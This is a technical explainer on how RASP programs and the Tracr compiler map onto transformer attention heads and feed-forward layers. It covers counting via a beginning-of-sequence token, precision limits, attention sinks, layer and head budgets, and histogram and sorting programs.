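An attention head can't directly output the number of positions it selects, because it returns an average. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) illustrates the problem with the inputs "10" and "1100". Half the digits in each are 1s, so a head that ignores position averages them to the same result. A transformer with neither position encodings nor a causal mask can't count at all, because its heads pass on only proportions.

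### Adding one position with a known value

Suppose a row selects w positions. Add one more position that every row selects, and give it the value 1 while all other positions have the value 0. The head now averages a single 1 and w zeros:

```
x = 1/(1 + w)
w = 1/x − 1
```

The head computes the first line, and a feed-forward layer can compute the second. The more positions the row selects, the less the 1 contributes to the head's average, and the feed-forward layer computes the count from that average.

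The BOS token § is the obvious choice for the extra position, because it isn't part of the text and no program needs to count it. It also makes the two inputs above distinguishable, since a head that attends equally to every position gives § a weight of 1/3 on "§10" and 1/5 on "§1100".

### The 2021 code

Weiss and colleagues define `selector_width` using only `select`, `aggregate` and elementwise operations. Slightly condensed, their code for a selector `sel` is:

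```
light0     = indicator(indices == 0)
or0        = sel or select(indices, 0, ==)
and0       = sel and select(indices, 0, ==)
or0_0_frac = aggregate(or0, light0)
or0_width  = 1/or0_0_frac
and0_width = aggregate(and0, light0, 0)
bos_res    = or0_width - 1
nobos_res  = bos_res + and0_width
```

The first line sets `light0` to 1 at position 0 and 0 everywhere else. The selector `or0` selects everything `sel` does, plus position 0. Averaging `light0` over `or0` gives 1 divided by the number of positions selected in the row, and `or0_width` inverts this to get the number.

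If the input starts with §, the program only has to subtract 1 for position 0, which gives `bos_res`. This version needs one head because it doesn't use `and0`.

Without §, position 0 holds an ordinary token. If `sel` chooses it, subtracting 1 removes a position that should count. The selector `and0` chooses position 0 if `sel` does and nothing otherwise, so `and0_width` is 1 or 0, and adding it to `bos_res` corrects the count. This version needs two heads, which can be in the same layer because neither uses the other's output.

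Here are both versions with the selector "same token", at one "a" and one "b" of each input:

| | "§aabbaa", an a | "§aabbaa", a b | "aabbaa", an a | "aabbaa", a b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positions in `or0` | § and four a's | § and two b's | four a's | first a and two b's |
| `or0_0_frac` | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| `or0_width` | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| `bos_res` | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| `and0_width` | not used | not used | 1 | 0 |
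| result | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

In the third column, the first "a" is both the marked position and one of the four a's, so `or0` contains four positions instead of five. The second head corrects for this difference.

The two-head version is harder to turn into weights than it looks. A single first-layer head can't reproduce the `or` in `or0` for this selector. Also, `and0` has empty rows, such as the row for each "b" in "aabbaa", and here there is no BOS token to receive their attention. To avoid empty rows, the second head can always attend to position 0 and copy the token there to every position. The feed-forward layer can then check whether that token matches the local one. This still takes one head.

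### Length

The simplest use of the method is computing `length`. Every row already selects every position, including position 0, so the program doesn't have to add position 0 or correct the count for it.

RASP provides `length` as a built-in s-op, like `tokens` and `indices`. In a transformer, `tokens` and `indices` come with the embeddings, but computing `length` takes an attention head, and the result isn't available until the first layer's feed-forward part has inverted the average. To reverse a sequence, for example, position i has to attend to position `length - i - 1`, so the head that copies the token from there can't be in the first layer.

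Counting with a BOS token still works under a causal mask, but like `length`, it covers only the tokens so far. On "§hello", the tokens after § get counts of [1, 1, 1, 2, 1], because the first "l" can't attend to the second.

### Tracr's version

The Tracr compiler treats `selector_width` as a basic operation instead of using the 2021 code, and compiles it directly into one attention layer and one feed-forward layer. Lindner and colleagues explain that they do this because the most efficient way to count uses the BOS token, which every Tracr model has but the RASP program can't refer to.

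For counting, Tracr gives BOS the same logit as a selected position, instead of half that logit as in an ordinary `aggregate`. The head's value input is the dimension `tokens:bos`, which is 1 at BOS and 0 elsewhere, so the head outputs 1/(1 + w), where w is the selector width. The feed-forward layer converts this to w and clears whatever the calculation leaves at the BOS position.

A row that selects nothing needs no special treatment. All its attention goes to BOS, the head outputs 1, and the width is 1/1 − 1 = 0. The problem with `or` doesn't arise either, because no selector in a Tracr program can choose BOS, so no position receives a logit from both the selector and the BOS entry.

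### Why large counts are harder

The values that the head returns get closer together as the count rises:

| Counts to tell apart | Head outputs | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1/2 and 1/3 | 0.17 |
| 10 and 11 | 1/11 and 1/12 | 0.0076 |
| 50 and 51 | 1/51 and 1/52 | 0.00038 |
| 1,000 and 1,001 | 1/1001 and 1/1002 | 0.000001 |

The head's outputs for counts of w and w + 1 differ by 1/((1 + w)(2 + w)), so the gap shrinks roughly with the square of the count. Suppose the head's output is too low by 0.0002. The feed-forward layer then computes 1.0008 for a count of 1, which rounds correctly, but 50.53 for a count of 50, which rounds to 51.

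Attention that leaks to unselected positions is one source of error. If their logits are g below those of the selected positions, each adds e^(−g) to the count. With a gap of 5, a thousand unselected positions add 6.7. To keep the error below one half, g has to exceed the natural logarithm of twice the number of unselected positions, which is 7.6 for a thousand. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) likewise finds that the logits in a counting head must grow with the logarithm of the input length.

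The feed-forward layer's output also has to follow the curve 1/x, which is steepest where the head's outputs are closest together. Each hidden unit adds at most one bend, and no straight line passes through three points of this curve, so a layer that outputs every count up to n exactly needs a number of units proportional to n. Yehudai and colleagues state that any ReLU network precise enough to distinguish the counts needs a width that grows at least this fast, and they conclude that a transformer of fixed size can't count this way on arbitrarily long inputs.

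Their conclusion holds, but their growth rate is higher than necessary if the output only has to round to the right number. A straight segment that is exact where 1/x equals a and b has an error of at most (√b − √a)² between those points. For 100 and 112 that is 0.34, so one segment covers 13 neighbouring counts. The number of segments then grows with the square root of n, and about 45 are enough for inputs of a thousand tokens.

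Giving BOS more weight would also make large counts easier to tell apart. If BOS gets r times the weight of a selected position, the head outputs r/(r + w). With r = 50, counts of 50 and 51 give 0.500 and 0.495, a gap 13 times wider than with r = 1, the value Tracr uses. However, small counts move closer together, with 1 and 2 giving 0.98 and 0.96.

### Do trained models use separators to count?

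By 2021, researchers had noticed that trained transformers often attend to tokens with no content. Clark and colleagues reported in 2019 that many heads in the language model BERT sometimes focus on separator tokens, and speculated that a head does this as a "no-op" when it has nothing to contribute. Ebrahimi and colleagues found in 2020 that transformers learned bracket languages better with a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which the trained models treated as the bottom of a stack.

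Weiss and colleagues suggested that a separator could also provide a fixed signal from a neutral position, and that heads could count by using the dilution of that signal. Their evidence was the one-head transformer that learned the pattern "same token, or the key is §". That model's only task was counting, so it doesn't show what separators do in a general language model.

Later work has found that the first token gets a large amount of attention in such models. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that 78% of the heads in the largest Llama 3.1 model gave it more than 80% of their attention on average. In the smallest model, 46% of heads did.

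Barbero and colleagues argue that attention to the first token keeps a deep network from blending its tokens, because that attention doesn't mix in information from the others. They tested this on the language model Gemma 7B by changing one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracking how far the change spread to other positions. It spread much further when they removed the BOS token. They also trained small models on texts of different lengths and found that heavy attention to the first token hardly developed with short texts but became common with long ones, where there is more to blend.

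One head in Gemma's first layer behaves much like Tracr's ordinary `aggregate`. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to BOS otherwise. BOS has the smallest value vector, so the head adds almost nothing when there is no apostrophe. The head does no counting and uses BOS only as a default, as Tracr does by giving BOS half a logit.

The overall attention levels support the same conclusion. If BOS had the same logit as a selected position, it would get half the attention when a row selects one position and less when it selects more. A head that puts over 80% of its attention on BOS on average would then have to select nothing most of the time. Such a head could still be counting if BOS had a much higher logit than a selected position, as in the r = 50 example.

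A small value vector at BOS doesn't rule out counting either. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats the first token's value as zero and shows that the head then outputs the average over the other tokens, multiplied by 1 minus the first token's share of the attention. With equal logits, this multiplier is w/(1 + w), which is 4/5 for four selected positions and 2/3 for two. If the values at the selected positions share some component, a feed-forward layer could recover the count from w/(1 + w) just as well as from 1/(1 + w).

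Asking whether the token has to be BOS doesn't help either, because the two-head counting program and a no-op both work with whatever token comes first. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) points out that models without a BOS token also attend heavily to position 0. In one such model that Barbero and colleagues trained, 65% of heads gave the first token more than 30% of their attention.

Other proposals give these tokens an active role that isn't counting. *Attention Sinks* (2025) constructs a two-layer transformer in which every token after a separator attends only to the separator and picks up a tag from it, so that the second layer can average the tagged tokens. *BOS Summary* (2026) reviews the no-op explanation and an argument that the first token encodes global information that shapes the model's output, but it doesn't review counting as an explanation.

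Attention weights and value sizes alone can't settle the matter. A direct test would redirect attention away from the separator and check whether the model's count changes. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test with newlines in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper studies how the model breaks lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last newline.

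Several heads in the first layer attend to the previous newline for a number of tokens that differs by head, then spread their attention over recent tokens. While a head attends to the newline, it contributes a low estimate of the character count, based on an average of about four characters per token, and afterward it contributes a higher one. The heads also correct for tokens longer or shorter than average. The sum of five such heads accounts for 93% of the variation in the true count.

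Gurnee and colleagues then inserted "@@" into ordinary text. In files that list changes to code, this string marks a place where a line's count might need to restart. The heads now attended to "@@" as well as the newline, and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of the line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to have a larger one.

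So at least one large language model uses a separator to count, as Weiss and colleagues conjectured, though by a different method. Its heads measure the distance from the newline and add up several rough estimates, whereas `selector_width` counts matching positions with one head and inverts the result. The finding concerns only newlines, and the evidence on the first token still favours the no-op explanation.

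## Elementwise operations as feed-forward layers

The formula 1/x − 1, which turns a counting head's output into a count, is an elementwise operation because it uses only a single number at a single position. RASP allows practically all elementwise operations. A program can do arithmetic (`indices + 1`), make comparisons (`balance < 0`), check a value against a fixed list (`tokens in ["a", "b", "c"]`) or choose between values with a conditional. For example, `tokens if indices % 2 == 0 else "-"` turns "hello" into "h-l-o".

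RASP also accepts `"i" in tokens`, which checks whether "i" occurs anywhere in the input. It therefore needs an attention head, even though it looks like an elementwise operation.

Weiss and colleagues justify this freedom with the universal approximation theorem, which Hornik, Stinchcombe and White published in 1989. The theorem is roughly that a feed-forward network with one hidden layer can approximate almost any function as closely as we like if the hidden layer is wide enough. The hidden layer is the vector between the two matrices, and its entries are called hidden units. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the width will be reasonable or that training will find the right weights.

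Lindner and colleagues needed actual weights for Tracr. Tracr lists every value an s-op can take, so it only has to handle a finite number of cases correctly. It uses one construction for categorical values and another for numerical values.

### One category: a lookup table

Suppose the vocabulary is a, b, c, d, e and a program labels each token as a vowel (V) or a consonant (C). The first matrix of the feed-forward layer is the table of answers:

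```
          V     C
a         1     0
b         0     1
c         0     1
d         0     1
e         1     0
```

The one-hot vector for "e" selects the last row, [1, 0]. ReLU, the function max(0, x), leaves 0s and 1s unchanged. The second matrix then copies the answer into the output's block of the residual stream. The layer needs two hidden units, one for each possible answer.

The ReLU has no effect here, so the whole operation is linear and an attention head could do it alone. In `frac_prevs`, Tracr builds a feed-forward layer to compute `is_x`, although the value-output matrix could read the dimension `tokens:x` directly.

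### Two categories: a table of pairs

The "h-l-o" program depends on both the token and the position, so a table for either one alone isn't enough. Tracr gives every pair of values its own hidden unit:

```
hidden(t, i) = max(0, [token is t] + [index is i] − 1)
```

Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. At position 1 of "hello", the unit for ("e", 1) gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A unit that matches only the token or only the position gets 0, and one that matches neither gets −1, which the ReLU raises to 0. So exactly one unit is active, and the second matrix maps that unit to its output, "-".

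With four different letters and five positions, this takes 4 × 5 = 20 hidden units. In general, the width is the product of the two sizes, though a particular function may need far fewer units. Five would be enough here, with one unit per letter to test for that letter at an even position and a fifth to detect odd positions. Tracr's table works for any function of two categorical variables, but it doesn't use patterns like this one to reduce the width.

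The same line of RASP code can describe feed-forward layers that work in different ways, including ways that a trained network can find but a person would be unlikely to write down. Take addition on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. A lookup table for it needs 144 hidden units, each acting as an on-off switch for one pair of numbers. *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration* analyses a small trained model that does this kind of addition and argues that its hidden units together approximate an integral, much as thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve.

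### Numbers: cutting the range into steps

Tracr handles numerical inputs, which have no one-hot vector to look up, by dividing the number line into intervals, one around each value the input can take. It then assigns an output to each interval.

A counting head outputs x = 1/(1 + w) for a count of w. For counts from 0 to 5, x is one of six values, so five cuts separate them. The cuts go halfway between neighbouring values:

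| x | Count | Next cut above x |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 5 | 0.183 |
| 1/5 | 4 | 0.225 |
| 1/4 | 3 | 0.292 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 0.417 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | none |

Two hidden units make a step at a cut t:

```
step_t(x) = max(0, L·(x − t) + 1) − max(0, L·(x − t))
```

Here L is a large constant. The step is 0 when x is below t − 1/L and 1 when x is at or above t, with a short ramp in between. The layer starts from 5 and subtracts all five steps. For x = 1/3, three steps equal 1, so the output is 2. The layer takes ten hidden units, plus one that is always on to supply the 5. Counts up to 100 would take 201 hidden units.

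A layer could instead join the six points with straight lines, which needs only about half as many units. But the line between counts of 5 and 4 has a slope of −30, so if x is too high by 0.005, the count is off by 0.15. With steps, the count stays exact, because 1/6 + 0.005 is still below the first ramp. Steps can also produce a one-hot vector directly if the second matrix writes to a different dimension for each interval, which is useful when a later head has to match on the count.

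The ramps must fit between the values, which gets harder as the counts grow. With L = 100, each ramp is 0.01 wide, narrow enough for counts up to 6. If the layer must handle counts up to 7, the lowest ramp reaches x = 1/8, and the layer outputs 6.89 instead of 7. Counts up to 100 need an L of more than 20,000, and weights that large can also cause numerical errors.

Comparisons have the same limitation. The test `balance < 0` jumps from true to false at a single point. A ReLU network's output is continuous and can only approximate that jump with a steep ramp, so the test is exact only if no possible balance falls on the ramp.

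### Why consecutive operations merge

Consecutive elementwise operations depend only on values at the same position, so together they form one function of those values, which one feed-forward layer can compute. The 2021 counting code, for instance, inverts an average, subtracts 1 and adds a correction, all in the same layer. Tracr also combines consecutive elementwise operations where it can. Without merging, each operation in a long formula would need its own transformer layer, and the attention parts between them would do nothing.

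Merging can make the layer much wider, though. Suppose a position holds three digits as one-hot vectors and a program adds them up. A single table of all triples needs 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 hidden units. If one feed-forward layer adds the first two digits, using 100 units, the sum has only 19 possible values, and a second layer can add the third digit with 19 × 10 = 190. The two-layer version uses 290 units instead of 1,000. (If the digits were stored as plain numbers, adding them would take only two units, one for positive results and one for negative.)

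Merging also affects how many layers the reversal program needs. Its copying head can be in the second layer only if the first feed-forward layer both recovers the length and computes `length - indices - 1`. Tracr can't merge these operations because it compiles counting as a fixed unit, so the subtraction can't happen before the second layer and the copying head can't come before the third.

### Before the first aggregate

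Before the first `aggregate`, elementwise operations can use only the token and index at each position, no matter how many of them a program applies. In "hello", position 2 has the token "l" and the index 2, and any value computed from these would be the same if the other four letters were different.

Early elementwise operations can still help prepare keys, queries and values. A value that depends only on the token can go into the token embedding, and one that depends only on the index can go into the position embedding, both without a feed-forward layer. A value that depends on both, such as a marker that is "first" at position 0 and the token itself elsewhere, generally needs a feed-forward layer before the head that uses it.

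### The sandwich transformer

Weiss and colleagues used this point to interpret a result about the order of a transformer's sublayers. In *Improving Transformer Models by Reordering their Sublayers*, Press, Smith and Levy (2019) trained language models with 16 attention and 16 feed-forward sublayers in various orders. The standard alternating order had an average perplexity of 18.65, where lower perplexity means the model is less uncertain about the next word. Of 20 random orders, seven did at least as well, and the better ones tended to have more attention sublayers near the input and more feed-forward sublayers near the output.

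Press and colleagues then designed a "sandwich" with six attention parts at the bottom, six feed-forward parts at the top and the usual alternation in between. It averaged 17.98 over five training runs without adding parameters. They had no explanation for the improvement.

In the RASP interpretation, feed-forward layers at the bottom of a transformer are mostly wasted because they can use only one token and its position. Several attention layers at the bottom can gather a lot of information early, which later feed-forward layers can process. Weiss and colleagues offered this as an explanation of the published results but didn't test it experimentally.

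The argument explains why early feed-forward parts might hurt, but not why the sandwich beats the standard order. Any RASP program that fits the sandwich also fits the standard model, which has the same number of attention parts and a feed-forward part after each. The six feed-forward parts at the top of the sandwich don't help in RASP, because consecutive elementwise operations merge into one. They could help a real network, where each feed-forward part has a limited width and six in a row can compute more than one can, but RASP leaves out that limit.

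Two other results from the same experiments also fit poorly with the RASP argument. Press and colleagues trained a model with all 16 attention parts first and all 16 feed-forward parts last. In RASP, this order is a severe restriction. For example, no head could use a count to decide where to attend, because the inversion that produces the count would come after all the attention. Yet the model's perplexity was 18.82, about the same as with the standard order. Reordering also made no significant difference in machine translation, although the RASP argument isn't specific to language modelling.

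### What a budget in layers and heads leaves out

Since RASP doesn't limit elementwise operations or the precision of numbers, a program can do nearly all its computation in them. Reversing a string of digits is an extreme example. On "314", the program multiplies each digit by 10 to the power of its index, which gives 3, 10 and 400. A head that attends equally to every position averages these to 413/3. The same head also averages a marker for position 0, which gives 1/3. Dividing the first average by the second leaves 413 at every position. Position 0 then takes the hundreds digit, position 1 the tens and position 2 the units, so the output is "413".

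Counting only aggregations, as RASP's compiler does, this program needs one layer with one head, while the usual reversal program needs two layers. The trick works for any other task too. Once every position holds the whole input as a single number, along with its length, the rest is one elementwise operation. (A real transformer would need an extra layer at the start to compute the products.)

The step construction can require a very wide layer because it needs a cut between each pair of neighbouring values. Weiss and colleagues trained their reversal models on inputs of up to 100 tokens with an alphabet of 100 symbols. If an input of the maximum length were packed into one number, that number would have 100¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, possible values, while their models had 512 hidden units in each feed-forward layer.

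We can also check more ordinary programs against that width. Counting to 100 with steps takes 201 hidden units, which fits. A table that combines every length with every position takes 10,000 units, or about 5,000 without the pairs that can't occur, and either is too many. The trained reversal models were almost perfectly accurate, so they must have computed where to attend with fewer hidden units than the table needs.

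Budgets are therefore comparable only between programs whose elementwise operations are about equally simple. If a trained transformer uses fewer layers than the RASP program for the same task, it may be doing the work of the extra layers in a feed-forward layer, as one-layer models trained to sort appear to do.

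## Counting the layers and heads a program needs

A budget (L, H) gives the number of layers a RASP program compiles to and the number of heads in its widest layer. Weiss and colleagues find both by tracing how the program's output depends on its input. For a short program, anyone can do this by hand:

1. Start from the output and trace everything it depends on, back to `tokens` and `indices`. Ignore any s-op that the output never uses.
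2. Treat each `aggregate` as an attention head and place it one layer after the latest `aggregate` it depends on. It can depend on others through the values it averages or through the keys and queries of its selector. If it depends on none, it goes in layer 1.
3. Place each elementwise operation in the feed-forward part of the earliest layer that holds all its inputs.
4. If two aggregates in the same layer use the same selector, merge them into one head.
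5. Count the layers to get L, and count the heads in the widest layer to get H.

Placing the operations amounts to giving every s-op a level:

```
level(tokens), level(indices), level(constant)  =  0
level(elementwise operation)  =  highest level among its inputs
level(aggregate)              =  1 + highest level among its keys, queries and values
```

An `aggregate` at level 2 is a head in layer 2, and L is the level of the output. A program's depth therefore depends on its longest chain of aggregates, each using the result of the one before. Ten aggregates that use only `tokens` and `indices` fit in one layer, while a chain of three needs three layers.

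Two of RASP's built-in operations contain aggregates that don't appear in the program. `length` takes one head, and `selector_width` takes one head with a BOS token and two without.

Elementwise operations at level 0 add nothing to this count, although one that combines a token with its position may need a feed-forward layer before the first head.

Some tasks need no aggregates. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) studies three simple operations on strings: reversing, copying, and swapping "a" and "b". Copying and swapping use only the token at each position, so a program for either can stay at level 0, but reversing needs an aggregate to move tokens between positions.

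### Reversal

The RASP program for reversal is a single line:

```
reverse = aggregate(select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==), tokens)
```

Position i has to fetch the token at position `length - i - 1`. On "hey", the length is 3, so the queries are 2, 1 and 0, and the selector is:

```
                         key 0   key 1   key 2     result
position 0 (query 2)       F       F       T          y
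position 1 (query 1)       F       T       F          e
position 2 (query 0)       T       F       F          h
```

Each row selects exactly one position, so `aggregate` copies the token there unchanged.

The line contains only one visible `aggregate`, but `length` contains another, which averages a marker for position 0. The marker is at level 0 and the average is at level 1. `length` and `length - indices - 1` are also at level 1, because they are elementwise operations on that average. The `aggregate` that copies the tokens uses `length - indices - 1` as its query, so it is at level 2. On "hey", the two layers do the following:

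| Part of the transformer | What it computes | Result on "hey" |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, attention | average of the marker over all positions | [1/3, 1/3, 1/3] |
| Layer 1, feed-forward | `length`, then `length - indices - 1` | [3, 3, 3], then [2, 1, 0] |
| Layer 2, attention | `tokens` copied through the selector | [y, e, h] |
| Layer 2, feed-forward | nothing | unchanged |

Each layer has one head, so the budget is (2, 1). *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) assigns the operations to layers in the same way for the input "abcde", where the first head outputs 0.2 at every position. RASP's software can draw such a layout for any program and input.

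The copying head can't go in the first layer, however the program is written. In the first layer, the score between two positions depends only on the tokens and indices at those positions. Position 1 has to copy the "c" at position 2 in "abcd", but the "d" at position 3 in "abcde". The "b", "c" and "d" are at the same positions in both inputs, so when a first-layer head scores "c" and "d" from position 1, each token's score is the same in both inputs, and the head can't favour "c" in one and "d" in the other.

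### When heads merge

Lindner and colleagues' `pair_balance` program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are opening brackets, then subtracts the fraction that are closing brackets. It uses two aggregates with the same selector, which selects the current position and all earlier ones. One head can compute both fractions because its attention weights depend only on the selector, and its value-output matrix can carry both numbers.

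Dyck-1-PTF is the task of labelling every prefix of a bracket sequence as balanced, still completable or illegal. Weiss and colleagues' program for it also counts opening and closing brackets with one head, then reuses the same selector to check whether the balance was ever negative. The `aggregate` for this check needs the balance as input, so it can't share the head that counts the brackets and has to go in a second layer.

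### The published budgets

Weiss and colleagues published the following budgets. The last column gives the number of heads in each layer, found by applying the steps above to their code.

| Task | Budget (L, H) | Heads in each layer |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse | (2, 1) | 1, 1 |
| Histogram (how often each token occurs), with BOS | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Histogram, without BOS | (1, 2) | 2 |
| Double histogram (how many distinct tokens occur as often as this one), with BOS | (2, 2) | 2, 1 |
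| Sort, with BOS | (2, 1) | 1, 1 |
| Most frequent (distinct tokens in order of frequency), with BOS | (3, 2) | 2, 1, 1 |
| Dyck-1-PTF | (2, 1) | 1, 1 |
| Dyck-2-PTF, with an added operator | (3, 1) | 1, 1, 1 |
| Dyck-2-PTF, in standard RASP | (4, 2) | 1, 2, 1, 1 |

H is the number of heads in the widest layer. The program for listing tokens by frequency has a budget of (3, 2) but uses only four heads in total. Transformers usually have the same number of heads in every layer, so one built to that budget has six.

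Dyck-2-PTF has two budgets because Weiss and colleagues wrote two programs for it. One uses `select_best`, a hypothetical operator that keeps only the highest-scoring position among those a selector chose. Weiss and colleagues use that program's budget, (3, 1), in their experiments, so their results for this task don't directly test a standard RASP program.

The steps don't always find the smallest H, because they place every `aggregate` as early as they can. Suppose we add two aggregates with different selectors to the reversal program. Both use only `tokens`, and only a final elementwise step uses their outputs. The steps put them in layer 1 alongside the head for `length`, which gives a budget of (2, 3). Moving one to layer 2 would give (2, 2). None of the published programs has an `aggregate` that could be postponed like this without adding a layer.

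### How Tracr assigns layers

Tracr, the compiler that produces actual weights, often uses more layers. Each layer in a Tracr model has an attention part followed by a feed-forward part, and the program's operations have to fit into this fixed order. If the program has nothing for one of the parts to do, Tracr puts a no-op there, which adds nothing to the residual stream.

Take `frac_prevs`, which computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". It has one `aggregate`, which depends on no others, so the RASP count gives (1, 1). But Tracr uses a feed-forward layer to mark the x's, and the head that averages the marks has to come after it. The compiled model therefore has two layers:

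```
layer 1, attention      no-op
layer 1, feed-forward   is_x
layer 2, attention      frac_prevs
layer 2, feed-forward   no-op
```

(Lindner and colleagues count attention and feed-forward parts separately, so they describe this as a model with four layers.)

The same comparison for three of their other programs gives:

| Program | Layers in the RASP count | Layers in Tracr | No-ops in Tracr |
|---|---|---|---|
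| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 2 | first attention, last feed-forward |
| `pair_balance` | 1 | 2 | first attention |
| Sort, no repeated values | 2 | 2 | last feed-forward |
| Sort, repeated values allowed | 2 | 3 | first attention, last feed-forward |

`pair_balance` computes more than `frac_prevs` but needs no more layers. Tracr calculates the two fractions with parallel heads in the second layer, and the feed-forward part that `frac_prevs` leaves unused subtracts one from the other.

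The extra layer in `frac_prevs` is avoidable, since the token embedding could hold `is_x`. The extra layer in the program that sorts repeated values does work that the RASP count omits. The program breaks ties by adding a small multiple of the position to each value. Tracr's heads can compare only categorical values, so a feed-forward layer has to compute these sums and encode them as categories before the first useful head can compare them.

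Tracr's models are correct, but they can also have more layers than necessary because of how Tracr assigns operations to layers. Lindner and colleagues describe finding the smallest arrangement as a combinatorial optimisation problem, which they chose to solve approximately. Tracr first finds the longest path from the input to each operation, which gives an upper limit on the layer the operation needs. It then uses heuristics to combine layers whose operations can run in parallel. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes the extra layers as a frequent problem. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a constraint solver could reduce this inefficiency.

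Even with a better assignment, reversal would take at least three layers in Tracr instead of two, because Tracr can't merge the subtraction into its fixed counting unit.

### What the budget means

If a RASP program solves a task, and each of its operations can run in the part of the transformer that the count assigns to it, then a transformer with L layers of H heads can do the task. The count is therefore an upper bound on the layers and heads the task requires.

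In their conclusion, Weiss and colleagues describe the budget differently, as the "minimum number of layers and maximum number of heads" that a program requires. L is the smallest number of layers that can hold the program's longest chain of aggregates, and H is the largest number of heads in any layer. This description is consistent with an upper bound because it refers to the program instead of the task, and another program for the same task might have a shorter chain.

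The usual program for reversal needs at least two layers, but the program that packs the whole input into one number has a budget of (1, 1). The example of "abcd" and "abcde" shows that no first-layer head can fetch the right token by itself. It doesn't rule out a one-layer transformer in which attention gathers information about the whole input and the feed-forward part computes the answer. Proving that a task needs two layers requires ruling out every one-layer solution.

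Different algorithms for the same task can need different numbers of layers. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* uses six RASP programs to check whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of them sort the list before checking it, and the sorting takes two layers. The other two look for repeated numbers, and counting how often each number occurs takes one layer.

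Reversal has a budget of (2, 1) for an input of any length, but for some tasks the known programs get deeper as the problem gets larger. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) studies graphs in which several arms extend from a central node, and the model has to find the arm that leads to a given target. It gives four RASP algorithms for the version in which the graph's edges appear in random order. The simplest algorithms follow an arm one step at a time, and each step takes at least one layer, so the number of layers grows in proportion to the length of the arms.

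As the path-star paper notes, a RASP program shows only that a transformer can represent a solution, so the program's upper bound on size could still be correct even if a transformer of that size fails to learn the task. If a smaller transformer succeeds, the bound is correct but larger than necessary.

### Assumptions and omissions

The upper bound depends on several idealised assumptions. One is that a single head can produce any selector in the program, which isn't true of the histogram program without BOS. Another is that attention stays sharp however long the input is. Weiss and colleagues point out that programs like their sorting algorithm work in RASP for any length and alphabet, but a real transformer needs sufficiently stable token and position embeddings to run them.

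A budget also leaves out how wide a working model's vectors and feed-forward layers must be, and how precise its numbers must be. Weiss and colleagues' standard program for brackets has a budget of (4, 2) whether there are two types of bracket or a hundred. Extra types only lengthen the list of matching pairs that an elementwise operation checks, but a real model would need room to represent them.

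The reversal program likewise needs the same number of layers and heads for 3 tokens as for 100, although longer inputs need wider layers and more precise numbers. Weiss and colleagues' reversal experiments used 100 symbols and 100 positions. Tracr's one-hot encoding would then need 100 dimensions each for the tokens, the positions, the positions to copy from and the output, or 400 in total. The trained models used 256-dimensional vectors, so they must have stored this information more compactly or used a different method.

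## Programs for histograms and sorting

Four of the programs in the budget table build on one another. The histogram counts how often each token occurs, the double histogram counts how many distinct tokens share each frequency, and the sorting program counts how many tokens are smaller than each token. The program that lists tokens by frequency combines the histogram, the sorting program, and the double histogram's step for finding the first copy of each token. All four count with `selector_width`. The versions below start every input with the BOS token §, so each count takes only one head.

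### The histogram

```
hist = selector_width(select(tokens, tokens, ==))
```

The head attends to every copy of the token and to §. The feed-forward part of the same layer then turns the share of attention on § into a count. On "§aba":

| | § | a | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positions attended to | 0 | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 2 | 0, 1, 3 |
| share of attention on § | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| `hist` | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

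In their slides for a 2025 practical session, Weiss and colleagues build up to this program from an easier task, counting the a's in an input. A head can average a sequence that is 1 at every "a" and 0 elsewhere, and a feed-forward layer can multiply the average by the length to get the count. In a histogram, however, each position counts its own token. A position has the same value for every query that attends to it, so an "a" can't contribute 1 to the other a's and 0 to the b's. The program therefore has to put the condition that tokens match in the selector and average a marker that is 1 at only one of the selected positions.

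Position 0 can serve as that position without a head to find it, so the count can stay in the first layer. The first copy of each token could also serve, but finding it takes a separate head, which would push the count into the second layer.

### The double histogram

The double histogram gives, for each token, the number of distinct tokens that occur exactly as often. In "§aaabbccdef", d, e and f each occur once, so the answer for each of them is 3. Weiss and colleagues' program, slightly condensed, is:

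```
hist      = selector_width(select(tokens, tokens, ==))
prev_copy = select(tokens, tokens, ==) and select(indices, indices, <)
has_prev  = aggregate(prev_copy, 1, 0) > 0
reprs     = select(hist, hist, ==) and select(has_prev, False, ==)
hist2     = selector_width(reprs)
```

`has_prev` is true wherever the same token has already appeared. It averages a sequence of 1s, which can't give a count but does show whether the row selected anything. The average is 1 if the row selected something, and `aggregate` returns the default of 0 otherwise.

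The selector `reprs` then picks one representative of each token with the right frequency, namely its first copy:

| | § | a | a | a | b | b | c | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `hist` | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `has_prev` | F | F | T | T | F | T | F | T | F | F | F |
| `hist2` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

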